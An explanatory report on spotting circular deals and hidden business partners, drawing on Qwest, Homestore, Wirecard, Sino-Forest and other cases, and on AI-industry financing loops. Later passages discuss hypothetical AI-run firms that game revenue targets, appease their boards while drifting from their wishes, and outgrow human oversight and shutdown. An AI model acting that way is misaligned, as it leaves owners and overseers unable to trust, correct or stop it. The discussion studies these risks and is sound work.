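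Evidence is more useful if it would differ depending on which explanation is true. If Song Hong's owners created Lam Son because of a tariff or a licensing rule, Song Hong's other American customers should start to receive motors from Lam Son at about the same time. If Song Hong keeps shipping to them under its own name and only the pump maker's motors go through Lam Son, the reason must be particular to the pump maker. The pump maker might have asked for longer to pay, and its accounts could show whether it was taking longer to pay its suppliers.

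## When do circular deals signal false revenue?

An intermediary can also carry a firm's own money back to it, disguised as a sale. On a counterparty map, such a deal is a loop, a chain of payments that starts and ends at the same firm after passing through one or more others. Most loops are harmless, such as when a law firm rents its office from a client who pays it for legal work. To find the harmful ones, an outsider has to work out why each payment was made.

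### Four kinds of loop

Suppose the pump maker sells $10 million of pumps to Clearwater, a new chain of clinics, and also transfers $10 million to it. The pumps cost $6 million to make.

If the pump maker is paying Clearwater to test a new pump on patients, the deal is reciprocal trade. The pump maker books $10 million of revenue and $10 million of research costs. The payments cancel out, but the revenue is real because Clearwater needed pumps and the pump maker needed the tests.

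If the pump maker lends Clearwater the $10 million, the deal is vendor financing, in which the seller provides the buyer's money. The pump maker records the loan as an asset and the sale as revenue, so it reports a $4 million profit before any patient has paid. If the clinics do well, Clearwater repays the loan and the profit was real. If the clinics fail, the pump maker writes off the loan and loses the $6 million it spent on the pumps, less whatever it recovers by reselling them.

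In a round-trip sale, Clearwater doesn't want the pumps. The pump maker pays a software company $10 million for a program it doesn't need. The software company passes the money to Clearwater as a consulting fee, and Clearwater uses it to buy pumps that cost $6 million to make. The pump maker books the $10 million of revenue at once but spreads the cost of the software over ten years, so its profit rises by $3 million this year, even though the deal loses $6 million over the ten years. The money goes through the software company because a seller that pays its customer directly must normally subtract the payment from revenue, unless it gets something of equal value in return.

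*Representation Learning on Graphs to Identifying Circular Trading* (2022) explains how fraudsters use loops of invoices to hide false ones under India's goods and services tax. Suppose the tax is 10 percent. A dealer sells $10 million of pumps to small clinics, collects $1 million of tax and gives them no invoices. It then writes an invoice for the same $10 million to a builder that bought no pumps, and the builder uses it to claim a $1 million tax credit. To hide the false invoice among others, the dealer sets up shell companies that "sell" one another goods at high prices. Each shell owes as much tax on its sales as it can reclaim on its purchases, so the loop costs almost nothing.

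### Telecom swaps, 1999 to 2001

In the late 1990s, Qwest and Global Crossing built fiber-optic networks and sold other carriers the right to use part of their capacity for a set number of years. When demand fell, carriers began to buy capacity from one another.

Suppose each of two carriers sells the other a 20-year right for $100 million. Each books $100 million of revenue immediately, records its purchase as an investment and spreads the cost over 20 years, at $5 million a year. Both seem to be growing, but neither has any more cash.

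According to the SEC, Qwest used these swaps, along with one-time equipment sales, to fill the gap between its actual revenue and the revenue it had led investors to expect. Employees called the deals "one hit wonders". Internet News' *Another Shoe Drops* reported that 220 capacity deals from 1999 to 2001 were in question, and that Qwest's initial analysis found it had wrongly recognized about $1.16 billion of revenue from them. Booking the revenue immediately broke the rules partly because of "grooming", the practice of moving a customer's capacity elsewhere on the network after selling it, which the SEC described in its complaint. Qwest settled the fraud charges for $250 million, according to Accounting Today's *Qwest Settles SEC Fraud Charges for $250M*.

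Global Crossing made similar deals, which the SEC found were a "substantial source" of its 2001 results, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal. A whistleblower alleged that it had booked $150 million of "cash revenue" from one carrier, 360Networks, without receiving any cash, according to Channel Futures' *Tricks of the Trade*. The company later said it would restate most of its 2001 results. The SEC closed the case in 2005 without finding fraud or imposing a fine, but it found that the company had broken reporting rules, according to Converge Digest (2005). Whether a swap is fraudulent depends largely on whether both sides need the capacity and what they tell investors.

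An outsider could have looked for swaps by comparing a carrier's revenue with the cash it had left after capital spending. A swap adds to revenue but leaves that cash unchanged, so a carrier whose revenue grew much faster than the cash was worth a closer look. The comparison could not prove a swap, because a carrier honestly building a network would show the same pattern. Identifying the partner was harder, because a carrier did not have to report the partner as a major customer if the swap was worth less than 10 percent of revenue.

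Qwest's equipment sales could also be circular. It sold $450 million of equipment to KMC Telecom and then bought internet services from it, according to Tech Monitor. Internet News' *SEC Opens Informal Inquiry into Qwest* reported that the SEC was examining equipment sales to companies that Qwest bought services from or had helped to finance. Someone with separate lists of Qwest's customers and suppliers could have found such companies by looking for names on both.

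### Homestore's hidden third party

Homestore, a real estate website, used a longer loop in 2001. It wanted to exchange advertising with a media company, but accounting rules limited the revenue it could book from barter (trade without cash). According to the SEC, its employees therefore put third parties between the two companies. Homestore paid vendors inflated prices for products and services, and the vendors bought advertising from the media company. The media company then bought advertising from Homestore, which booked its own returning cash as revenue.

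The scheme overstated Homestore's advertising revenue by $46 million, or 64 percent, over three quarters, according to the SEC's *Homestore Inc*. Genuine advertising revenue was therefore about $72 million. Three executives pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

This loop was much harder to see from outside than a swap. On a map of Homestore's direct partners, the media company would have looked like an ordinary customer that paid in cash, and the vendors like ordinary suppliers. The vendors completed the loop by buying advertising from the media company, and those purchases appeared in the vendors' and the media company's books, not Homestore's. An outsider might have noticed that Homestore was spending more on outside products as its advertising revenue rose, while many other internet companies were failing. Proving the loop would have taken bank records or a tip from an insider.

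### How to search for loops

Tax officials and banks can search for loops because they have the transactions. They start from one firm, follow its payments for two, three or four steps (Homestore's loop had three), and record every path that leads back. They then keep the loops in which the amounts are similar and the payments follow one another within, say, 60 days. Strict rules miss loops whose organizers vary the amounts. Homestore's inflated prices would have made the amounts differ wherever the vendor also supplied something real.

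Many loops arise by chance. Suppose an economy has 400,000 firms with 40 suppliers each on average, or 16 million links. If firms chose partners at random, the chance that firm s buys from firm c would be roughly

(number of suppliers of s × number of customers of c) ÷ (total links)

For two average firms, that is 40 × 40 ÷ 16 million, or one in 10,000. If the pump maker has 200 suppliers and 100 customers, they form 20,000 pairs, and a pair closes a three-step loop if the supplier buys from the customer. The pump maker should be in about two such loops by chance. If one of its customers is a large medical distributor with 5,000 customers of its own, each of the pump maker's suppliers has a one-in-80 chance of buying from that distributor, which gives 2.5 expected loops through the distributor alone.

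To see how many loops arise by chance, analysts can shuffle the links a thousand times, keeping each firm's number of suppliers and customers the same, and count the loops each time. If the pump maker is in 12 loops in the real network and 4 to 14 in the shuffled ones, its 12 loops are not evidence of false revenue. Even a count well above 14 might be innocent, because firms in the same industry or city trade with one another more than random networks allow. The reconstructed networks described earlier had far too few two-way links for the same reason.

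Mathews, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *An algorithmic approach to handle circular trading in commercial taxing system*, ran this kind of search on tax records from the Indian state of Telangana. The records came from a group of traders already known to have traded in circles, so the test could show that the method finds such a group, but not how often it would flag honest traders. False alarms are hard to measure because a tax office doesn't know which of the companies it hasn't caught are honest. Since honest companies are far more common than fraudulent ones, false alarms could easily outnumber real cases, as false links did among the pump maker's predicted suppliers.

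An outsider also can't see every link. If public records show a third of them, the rough estimate given earlier for semiconductor firms, the chance of seeing all three links in a Homestore-style loop is (1/3)³, or one in 27. For a two-link loop, it is one in nine.

### Who finances whom in the AI industry

The AI industry is the largest current example of circular deals, and the companies announce many of them. Chipmakers and cloud companies invest in AI developers, which spend heavily on chips and computing capacity, often buying them from those same investors. The table lists some of the biggest deals, with terms reported in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság's *Egymásnak adják a milliárdokat az AI-óriások* (2026), CNA's *Who's paying whom?* and Avcioglu's *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* (2026).

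| Parties | Support for the buyer | What the buyer agreed to buy or use |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and OpenAI | $30 billion for shares, and guarantees of up to $105 billion on data center leases | Nvidia systems for about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity |
| Amazon and OpenAI | Up to $50 billion for shares, with $15 billion first and the rest subject to conditions | $100 billion of Amazon cloud services over eight years, on top of an earlier $38 billion |
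| Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic | Up to $15 billion for shares | $30 billion of Microsoft cloud capacity |

Nvidia has also bought $2 billion of shares in CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's chips. It also agreed, in a deal worth $6.3 billion, to buy until April 2032 any capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to others.

Announcements are a poor guide to what the companies have signed, and even the signed amounts don't reliably show what they have paid. In September 2025, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. In December its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that the companies "still haven't completed a definitive agreement", according to Fortune (2025). By February 2026 Jensen Huang, then the chief executive, called the figure "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal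 circular risk?* (2026). In July, press reports put the next plan as high as $600 billion, according to Francis's *Is there an AI bubble?*, on a website that tracks these deals. The contract Nvidia signed in August was for at most $105 billion.

Avcioglu describes the terms that Nvidia disclosed to the SEC. SB Energy is developing a data center campus in Ohio that an OpenAI affiliate will rent. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia generally has to cover the difference between a guaranteed minimum value for the lease and whatever SB Energy recovers by finding another tenant or selling the building. OpenAI would then have to reimburse Nvidia, though it might not be able to if it were bankrupt. Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

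According to *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026), an analysis of the companies' filings, Nvidia paid that $1.5 billion in August. On November 17 Nvidia told shareholders that it had paid nothing under any guarantee, and it expects the first Ohio guarantee to take effect no earlier than the end of January 2028. A map of payments would therefore include the $1.5 billion and omit the $105 billion, although the guarantee may do more than the payment to get the data centers built.

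Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) gives figures for seven large technology companies from the Federal Reserve's November 2026 report on financial stability. By the second quarter of 2026, their guarantees and contract commitments had passed $2 trillion and leases that had not yet started were close to $1 trillion, while debt on their balance sheets was below $1 trillion. The Fed thought the largest companies might be able to absorb losses and protect the rest of the financial system, but that their exposure could be "substantially larger" than their balance sheets suggest (Schroeder, 2026, *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*).

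### Is the demand real?

Critics say that these deals make demand look stronger than it is. In The Straits Times' *Nvidia's web of AI bets*, Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, says that a chip sale to CoreWeave paid for with Nvidia's own money is "not as good" as a sale to Microsoft, which has paying customers further along the chain. Rana Foroohar of the Financial Times compares Nvidia with Cisco, which lent internet companies money to buy its equipment before the crash of 2001. Her article *This is the problem with the circular AI economy* cites an estimate by the research firm MacroStrategy that Nvidia's vendor financing has reached almost $700 billion, against $1.3 billion at Cisco in March 2001.

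The $700 billion figure seems to combine very different things. In October 2026 Nvidia's shares in other companies were worth $109.7 billion, according to ANI's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). Adding the $105 billion Ohio guarantee and roughly $36 billion of promises to buy or support cloud capacity gives about $250 billion, and much of that consists of promises Nvidia may never have to keep. Cisco's $1.3 billion, by contrast, was money customers already owed it.

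The critics have a stronger case about the buyers' income. Francis reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, against revenue of $17 billion in its latest quarter. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. Anthropic's revenue has been growing fast, and only about half of the commitments fall due before the end of 2030. But it can't pay the rest without much more revenue or new investors.

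The companies reply that the chips are real and in use. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ended October 25, 2026, about twice that of a year earlier. Its newest system, Vera Rubin, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of shipments, and the largest cloud companies had it running within about a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Huang also argues that leading AI developers are the first start-ups to need tens of billions of dollars rather than millions, and that Nvidia's money gives them time to succeed.

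Customers are installing the chips, which rules out a Homestore-style fraud for most of these sales. But the deliveries don't show whether customers could have bought so many chips without Nvidia's help. Nvidia also says that about half of its data center business comes from outside the largest cloud companies (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*). That shows a broad customer base, but this half includes CoreWeave and other cloud companies that Nvidia has financed, so circular sales are most likely there.

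Perera reports that Nvidia had committed a further $23 billion, mostly to buy shares, through January 2028. If all that money came back as chip orders, it would make up about 4 percent of Nvidia's revenue over those five quarters, even if revenue stopped growing. This rough estimate leaves out shares that Nvidia has already bought and the larger effect of its guarantees, which let customers borrow from banks that would otherwise refuse. Network World's *Nvidia's next move?* describes how Nvidia promises smaller cloud companies a minimum revenue, which reassures their lenders, in exchange for a share of anything they earn above it.

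These deals therefore look more like the pump maker's loan to Clearwater than like its round-trip sale. Whether the revenue lasts depends on businesses and consumers outside the loop, just as repayment of Clearwater's loan depends on its patients. A group of AI-run firms that traded only with one another would have no outside buyers.

Loops matter for drift because revenue targets encourage them. Qwest's managers turned to swaps when sales fell short, and an AI system rewarded for the pump maker's revenue could find the same deals without being told to. But a loop alone is weak evidence of false revenue. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements identified 972 investments by AI companies in other AI companies from 2021 to 2025. According to Világgazdaság, deals in which the investor and recipient also traded with each other made up 46.4 percent of the total value, counting the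 whole of each funding round. If that share held for the number of deals too, the likelihood ratio for an investment tied to trade would be at most 1 ÷ 0.464, or about 2.2, within the AI industry. The same loop could be stronger evidence in medical devices, but an outsider would first need to find out how often honest pump makers finance their customers.

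## How were fictitious and undisclosed business partners exposed?

A company can report false revenue without an independent partner's help by inventing a partner or secretly controlling one. Sino-Forest, Valeant, Wirecard and Luckin Coffee, all listed companies, had partners that turned out to be fictitious or closer to the company than investors knew. Outsiders raised doubts about all four, but the evidence that settled each case came mostly from inside the company, its auditor or its bank.

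### Sino-Forest and the suppliers it controlled

Sino-Forest, a timber company with shares listed in Toronto, said it bought standing trees in China and resold them. About 94 percent of its revenue from standing timber in 2007–2010 came through subsidiaries in the British Virgin Islands, which could not hold Chinese bank accounts. The subsidiaries sold trees to Chinese companies called authorized intermediaries, which were supposed to pay Sino-Forest's suppliers directly for the next purchase. The money therefore never reached Sino-Forest, so its bank statements could not confirm a sale.

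On June 2, 2011, Muddy Waters, a short seller (an investor that profits when a share price falls), called Sino-Forest a "near total fraud". The shares had closed at C$18.21 the day before and eventually fell to C$1.99. Sino-Forest's board appointed a committee of independent directors to investigate, but the committee's advisers learned little from visiting suppliers. They chose nine and interviewed four, at meetings that Sino-Forest's managers arranged and attended. To meet the head of Yuda Wood, the largest supplier, they had to agree not to take notes or ask questions.

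The Ontario Securities Commission's *Sino-Forest Corporation (Re)* (2017), a ruling after 188 days of hearings, explains what the visits had missed. Sino-Forest recorded purchases of 4.56 billion yuan (about $658 million) from Yuda Wood between 2007 and 2010. Yuda Wood's filings with the Chinese company registry reported only about 197 million yuan in revenue from Sino-Forest, 96 percent less. The commission heard that Chinese companies often understate revenue to save tax, but thought the gap was large enough to support the claim that the deals were fictitious.

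Another supplier, Kun'an, registered in January 2009 with capital of 500,000 yuan and became Sino-Forest's largest timber supplier that year, with recorded sales of 1.8 billion yuan ($264 million). It shared an address with a Sino-Forest subsidiary and reported no sales income to the registry. Sino-Forest recorded a purchase from Kun'an 11 days before Kun'an existed. An ordinary middleman might be new and share an address with a customer's subsidiary, but it would not report zero income after selling that much timber.

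An outsider who knew the suppliers' names could have checked the registry, but proof that Sino-Forest controlled Yuda Wood came from inside. In a 2006 email, employees discussed having Yuda Wood borrow money for Sino-Forest because Yuda Wood's "operating authority is 100% under our control". Sino-Forest held the USB key needed to make transfers from two of Yuda Wood's bank accounts. It had also provided $1.05 million of starting capital. Yuda Wood's nominal head had earned 5,200 yuan a month at a Sino-Forest subsidiary, and at 2006 exchange rates the capital equaled more than 130 years of that pay.

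The executives argued that control did not matter if prices were fair, that close cooperation was normal in Chinese business, and that the auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), had reviewed every contract in the arrangement without objecting to the reliance on Yuda Wood. The first argument is weak because a company that controls its supplier can set the price for both sides of the deal.

The Ontario Securities Commission found that Sino-Forest and four executives had committed fraud. It dismissed the fraud allegations against a fifth, Simon Yeung, but found that he had misled its staff, according to Lethbridge News Now's *Sino-Forest defrauded investors and misled investigators, OSC rules* (2017). The four executives appealed and lost, according to the commission's *Court dismisses appeal by former Sino-Forest executives* (2019). The commission ruled six years after the first public accusation.

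### Valeant's hidden pharmacy

Philidor, a mail-order pharmacy in Pennsylvania, was a real business that dispensed drugs. The drug company Valeant had not told investors that it had paid $100 million in December 2014 for an option to buy Philidor, or that it already included Philidor's results in its own accounts. Philidor brought in about 7 percent of Valeant's revenue in the third quarter of 2015, so even as an independent customer it would have been below the 10 percent threshold for disclosure.

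The first public clue was a lawsuit that R&O Pharmacy in California filed against Valeant in September 2015, after Valeant sent it a letter demanding almost $70 million for unpaid invoices. R&O said it had never received an invoice from Valeant. On October 19, the investigative journalist Roddy Boyd published an article connecting R&O to Philidor and Philidor to Valeant. Valeant disclosed its option to buy Philidor the same day, about six weeks after its letter to R&O.

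Two days later Citron Research, a short seller, accused Valeant of using a network of pharmacies to invent sales. Valeant replied that its accounting was correct, because it counted a sale through Philidor only when a patient received the drug. Valeant cut ties with Philidor on October 30, after the three largest US pharmacy benefit managers had dropped the pharmacy.

Later events supported part of Citron's case, but no one established its central claim that Valeant had invented sales. In 2016 Valeant said that it had booked about $58 million of 2014 revenue too early, by recording sales on delivery to Philidor before it bought the option to acquire the pharmacy. A jury convicted a Valeant manager and Philidor's chief executive in 2018 over a secret kickback of about $10 million. Valeant, by then called Bausch Health, paid $45 million in 2020 to settle SEC charges that included misleading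 investors about the sources of its growth.

### Wirecard's third-party processors

Wirecard, a German company, processed card payments for online merchants. It said that where it could not do this itself, it referred merchants to partner companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, which processed the payments. Wirecard booked the merchants' fees as revenue. Most of the money supposedly went into trust accounts in Asia, as security in case merchants had to give refunds.

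The Financial Times' *Wirecard* (2020) dates the first public attack on the company's accounts to 2008, long before doubts arose about these partners. The newspaper's reporters visited the Philippine partners and published their findings in March 2019. Two of the partners, PayEasy and Centurion, shared an office with a bus company, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Investigation Questions the Nature and Soundness of Wirecard Asian Partnerships*. The stated address of a third, ConePay, was the home of a family of 13 who had never heard of it. The bus company's owner, a former Wirecard partner, said that passengers used PayEasy to pay their fares.

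According to an internal spreadsheet provided by whistleblowers, three of these small companies produced about half of Wirecard's revenue in 2016 and 95 percent of its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. In October 2019, *Inside Wirecard* (McCrum, 2019) reported on a list of 34 clients whose payments the Dubai partner had supposedly handled. Eight had closed by the time payments appeared next to their names in 2017, and another 15 said they had never heard of the partner.

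Wirecard answered that the 34 names were labels, each covering hundreds of real merchants. This would explain all 15 denials, so the claim had to be tested separately. Wirecard's supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate. KPMG asked for a list of the real customers behind the labels in 2016–2018, but Wirecard never provided it.

In its *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020), KPMG concluded that it could not determine whether the partner revenue for those years existed. Using bank statements, it traced €85 million of partners' payments, about 8 percent of the total, to accounts at Wirecard's own bank. For the remaining €1 billion or so, it had only statements from the trustee who supposedly held the money.

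Two other tests looked reassuring but were weak evidence. KPMG searched company registers for 33 companies that Wirecard listed as customers for 2019 and found 32 of them, but a register entry proves only that a company exists, not that it used Wirecard's partner. KPMG also received more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019, which matched the partners' statements to within 0.017 percent. That match proves little if the records and statements might have come from the same people, and KPMG noted that its work on the December data was unfinished.

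The day after the date of KPMG's report, Wirecard (2020) told investors that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of falsified accounts. In May, Wirecard claimed in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) that the partner revenue had been "verified" to the standard of an annual audit.

EY, which also audited Wirecard, refused to sign the 2019 accounts, according to The Jakarta Post's *Philippines promises thorough probe of Wirecard, looking at 3 local payment firms* (2020). On June 18, 2020, Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion was missing from the trust accounts, and it collapsed a week later. The two Philippine banks named in the documents said the papers were forged and Wirecard was not their client, and the Philippine central bank said the money had never entered the country's financial system, according to Global Finance's *A Bankrupt Fintech's Big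 Sponsor*.

About 15 months passed between the published visits and the collapse. The criminal case has taken much longer, and the verdict is due on January 14, 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026). Markus Braun, the former chief executive, says that the partner business was real and that others stole the proceeds. In September 2026 the presiding judge in Munich said the trial had produced no indication that the business existed, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026).

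### Luckin's bulk buyers

According to the SEC (2020), Luckin Coffee, a Chinese coffee chain then listed on Nasdaq, invented more than $300 million of retail sales between April 2019 and January 2020 through companies connected to it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that much of this was coffee vouchers sold in bulk to companies that had no use for them. The Journal used registry records to link one buyer, Qingdao Zhixuan Business Consulting, to Luckin's chairman.

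The first public accusation against Luckin did not mention the bulk buyers. On January 31, 2020, Muddy Waters circulated an anonymous report based on more than 11,000 hours of video and the work of about 1,500 people sent to watch Luckin's shops. It concluded from customer counts that Luckin had overstated the number of items sold per shop by at least 69 percent in the third quarter of 2019. Luckin denied the claims and called the method flawed. Citron, another short seller, disagreed with Muddy Waters, saying that data on app use supported the company.

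Luckin's auditor, EY's Chinese firm, then found problems while checking the 2019 accounts. On April 2, two months after the report, Luckin announced that an internal investigation had found invented sales. The SEC alleged that employees had created a false operations database, altered bank records and inflated expenses to hide the fraud. Luckin agreed to pay $180 million without admitting or denying the charges, according to SHINE's *Luckin Coffee to pay US$180m penalty to settle accounting fraud charges*.

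### Where the decisive evidence came from

| Company | Evidence from its partners | What settled the matter | Time from first public doubt about the partners or sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sino-Forest | Suppliers' registry filings and a shared address | Internal emails and control of a supplier's bank accounts | 6 years, to the ruling |
| Valeant | A pharmacy's denial that it had received invoices | Valeant's disclosure of its option | 6 weeks |
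| Wirecard | A partner registered at a family home; clients who did not know the partner | The banks' denial that the accounts existed | 15 months |
| Luckin | Links between a buyer and the chairman, reported after the admission | The audit and an internal investigation | 2 months |

The most useful evidence came from asking the supposed partner. Registry records can be out of date and a small company may share an office, but when a company denies a large deal, the other firm has a specific claim to disprove. Valeant could disprove R&O's denial because R&O had sold Valeant's drugs through Philidor's network, but Wirecard never disproved the denials it faced.

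But an outsider needs a partner's name to question it. The reporters could call Wirecard's supposed clients only because whistleblowers had supplied the internal list. Someone with only the published accounts would not have known whom to call, just as outsiders cannot call the pump maker's unnamed Customer A.

Insiders help expose corporate fraud more generally. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and found that employees exposed 17 percent, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent.

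The people who ran all four companies hid or invented partners to mislead investors. A drifting AI-run firm might have no reason to do that. For example, if it had moved its motor orders to an uninspected plant, the plant would have premises, a bank account and a manager willing to confirm the sale.

### How an auditor confirms a partner

Suppose the pump maker's accounts show that its largest distributor owes it $20 million. The auditor writes to the distributor and asks it to confirm that amount or, better, to fill in the amount itself. The auditor should find the address, send the letter and receive the reply without going through the pump maker. If the distributor doesn't answer, the auditor can look for a later payment in the pump maker's bank statements and check that the pumps were delivered. To confirm cash, the auditor writes to the bank.

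At Wirecard, the trustee was the intermediary between the auditor, EY, and the bank. Each quarter the trustee reported only a total, not individual payments, and Wirecard adjusted its books to match. According to KPMG's *Bericht über die unabhängige Sonderuntersuchung* (2020), the bank that supposedly held the money was in Singapore. Press reports after the collapse said that EY had not asked this bank directly for information in its audits for 2016–2018.

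When KPMG asked for the bank's statements, Wirecard said the trustee had ended the relationship and no longer answered. A new trustee had supposedly moved the money to the two Philippine banks. In March 2020 an employee at a branch of one of them told KPMG's investigators in person that the bank held the money for Wirecard. KPMG also wanted written confirmation from the department that handled such requests, but the pandemic delayed it. Both banks later blamed individual employees for false documents. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies for two years.

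The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, has since tightened AS 2310, its standard for confirmations. The new version, adopted in 2023, applies to financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025. The old one required auditors to confirm what customers owed but had no specific requirement for cash. Auditors must now confirm cash held by others or directly inspect records kept by a knowledgeable outside source, such as the bank. The auditor, not the company's staff, must choose what to confirm, send the requests and receive the replies. Letters that ask for an answer only if the recipient disagrees are no longer enough by themselves.

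Wirecard was not listed in the United States, so the standard would not have covered it. A similar rule would at least have required its auditor to look beyond the trustee. It might not have caught a bank employee who lied, and it could fail with a partner like Yuda Wood. When EY asked Yuda Wood to confirm its dealings with Sino-Forest in 2009, Yuda Wood's accounting manager emailed Sino-Forest for the figures because the transactions were "not in the books of Yuda". Even if EY had controlled every letter, it could still have received the answer Sino-Forest wanted.

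### Accusations that did not hold up

Short sellers who accuse a firm make money if its share price falls, whether or not they are right, so regulators have reason to be wary of them. In 2019, Germany's financial regulator banned bets against Wirecard's shares for two months and filed a criminal complaint whose targets included Financial Times reporters. Its suspicion was misplaced in that case, but other accusers have been wrong.

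In 2012 Citron claimed that the Chinese property developer Evergrande was insolvent and had hidden this with false accounting. Four years later a Hong Kong tribunal found that the report was false or misleading and banned Citron's founder, Andrew Left, from trading in the city for five years. In 2024 Chinese regulators found that Evergrande's main subsidiary had inflated its revenue for 2019 and 2020 by about $78 billion. A company cleared of one accusation may still commit fraud later, though the 2024 finding does not make the 2012 report accurate.

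In a more recent case, the short seller Hindenburg Research accused India's Adani Group in January 2023 of hiding deals with companies connected to it. In September 2025 India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board, dismissed the allegations about loans that had passed through three outside companies. The borrowers had repaid the money with interest, and the rules at the time did not treat such indirect loans as deals between related parties, though India has since widened the definition. A map of Adani's counterparties could therefore have shown these links correctly without showing that anyone had broken a rule.

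Joshua Mitts, a law professor at Columbia, used share prices to look for signs of misleading accusations. He studied 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on medium-sized and large companies, published between 2010 and 2017. Prices tended to fall and then recover, as they would if many of the attacks were misleading. But a recovery shows only that investors changed their minds, and Mitts did not check each claim against a later ruling. His results also apply less to short sellers such as Muddy Waters, which publish under their own names and have a reputation to lose.

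All of this evidence omits cases that nobody noticed. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated in a later study that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. They based this on the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which forced its clients to find new auditors and exposed them to unusual scrutiny. If that rate holds for hidden partners, most companies that hide one never appear in lists like these.

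## Can an outsider measure a firm's dealings with AI-run entities?

The circular deals among AI companies ultimately depend on customers outside the circle. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 essay by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, describes a hypothetical group of companies that would no longer need outside customers. In his scenario, companies adopt software that manages staff and negotiates deals. Those that automate most strike deals fastest, so their rivals must automate too or fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing start to trade mostly with one another and become a "production web" that "can operate with no input from companies outside the web".

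The web of companies sells people plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to show in court that it does harm. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies serve people or only appease them. In one version of the story, the companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. By the time people are sure that the companies' goals differ from theirs, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down.

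### Would trade between AI-run firms be a sign of drift?

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that well-aligned companies would trade the same way. Suppose the pump maker's AI system buys motors from an AI-run plant because the plant answers in seconds, and the savings go to the pump maker's shareholders. The pump maker has joined the web, but its owners are getting what they want. Christiano asked when such a company would start using its resources against its shareholders' interests, a step he thought Critch's story left out.

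Critch answered that competition would push boards to give up control gradually. At first, the AI chief executive meets the board often to check that its decisions match what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to go ahead without them, even if the AI warns that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like all companies to slow down, but none can risk slowing down alone.

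Christiano replied that an AI is misaligned in the ordinary sense if it keeps its board content from one decision to the next while moving away from what the board really wants, so the fault lies in the AI and not in the trade. He also thought looking after people would cost companies too little to make them lose to rivals, whereas Critch expected small disadvantages to add up.

Critch's companies would have drifted, since their boards agreed to skip the meetings but did not want what followed. An outsider who looked only at their trading partners could not tell them apart from Christiano's. If 90 percent of drifting AI-run firms and 80 percent of other AI-run firms bought mainly from AI-run suppliers, the likelihood ratio would be 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1. Payments to owners might be more informative, because a company that serves its shareholders has to pay them eventually. But many healthy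 companies pay no dividends for years while they grow, so this test could take a long time.

Trade with AI-run firms can still show that a company depends on fewer people. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, depending on fewer people makes drift harder to correct, but it does not show that the company has drifted.

### Two shares and their limits

For a single firm, the natural measure is the share of its purchases and sales, by value, that it makes with AI-run entities. Suppose the pump maker buys $20 million of motors from an AI-run plant and sells $100 million of pumps to an AI-run distributor. Its purchases and sales total $600 million, so the share is 20 percent.

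To find out whether a group of firms is closing itself off, an outsider needs the share of the group's trade that stays inside it:

inside share = I ÷ (I + O)

I is the value of payments from one member to another, and O is the value of payments between members and everyone else. For the pump maker, the motor plant and the distributor, I is $120 million. The pump maker does $480 million of business with outsiders. Suppose the plant does $60 million with outsiders, and the distributor buys $800 million of other goods and sells $1 billion to hospitals. O is then $2.34 billion, and the inside share is about 5 percent. The three firms are far from a closed web, even though the pump maker does a fifth of its business with AI-run firms.

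Both shares will rise as AI-run firms become more common, even if nobody prefers to deal with them. If AI-run firms make a tenth of an economy's purchases and a tenth of its sales, and choose partners without regard to who runs them, 1 percent of all payments will pass between two AI-run firms and 18 percent between an AI-run firm and a partner that is not AI-run. The inside share is then 1 ÷ 19, or about 5 percent. If AI-run firms make half of all purchases and sales, it rises to a third. Only a share well above the one expected by chance would suggest that AI-run firms favor one another. Even an inside share of 99 percent would not mean that the group could survive alone if the other 1 percent paid for its computer chips.

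In practice an outsider sees only part of a firm's trade. Suppose public records show where $60 million, or 30 percent, of the pump maker's $200 million in spending goes, and a fifth of that $60 million, or $12 million, goes to AI-run firms. If none of the hidden $140 million goes to AI-run firms, their share of total spending is 6 percent, the lowest it can be. If all of it does, their share is 76 percent.

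The gap between the two limits always equals the hidden part, here 70 percentage points. Finding more AI-run suppliers within the visible part raises both limits by the same amount. If the AI-run share of the visible part rose from one-fifth to two-fifths the next year, the range would be 12 to 82 percent, and the true share could still have fallen from 70 to 15 percent. Assuming that the hidden suppliers resemble the visible ones would narrow the range, but the assumption is unsafe because shipping records and filings miss particular kinds of suppliers.

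The range also holds only if the outsider can tell who runs each visible supplier. Suppose $12 million goes to firms known to be AI-run and $18 million to firms known to be run by people, while the other $30 million goes to firms that could be either. The upper limit then rises to 91 percent.

### What would identify an AI-run partner?

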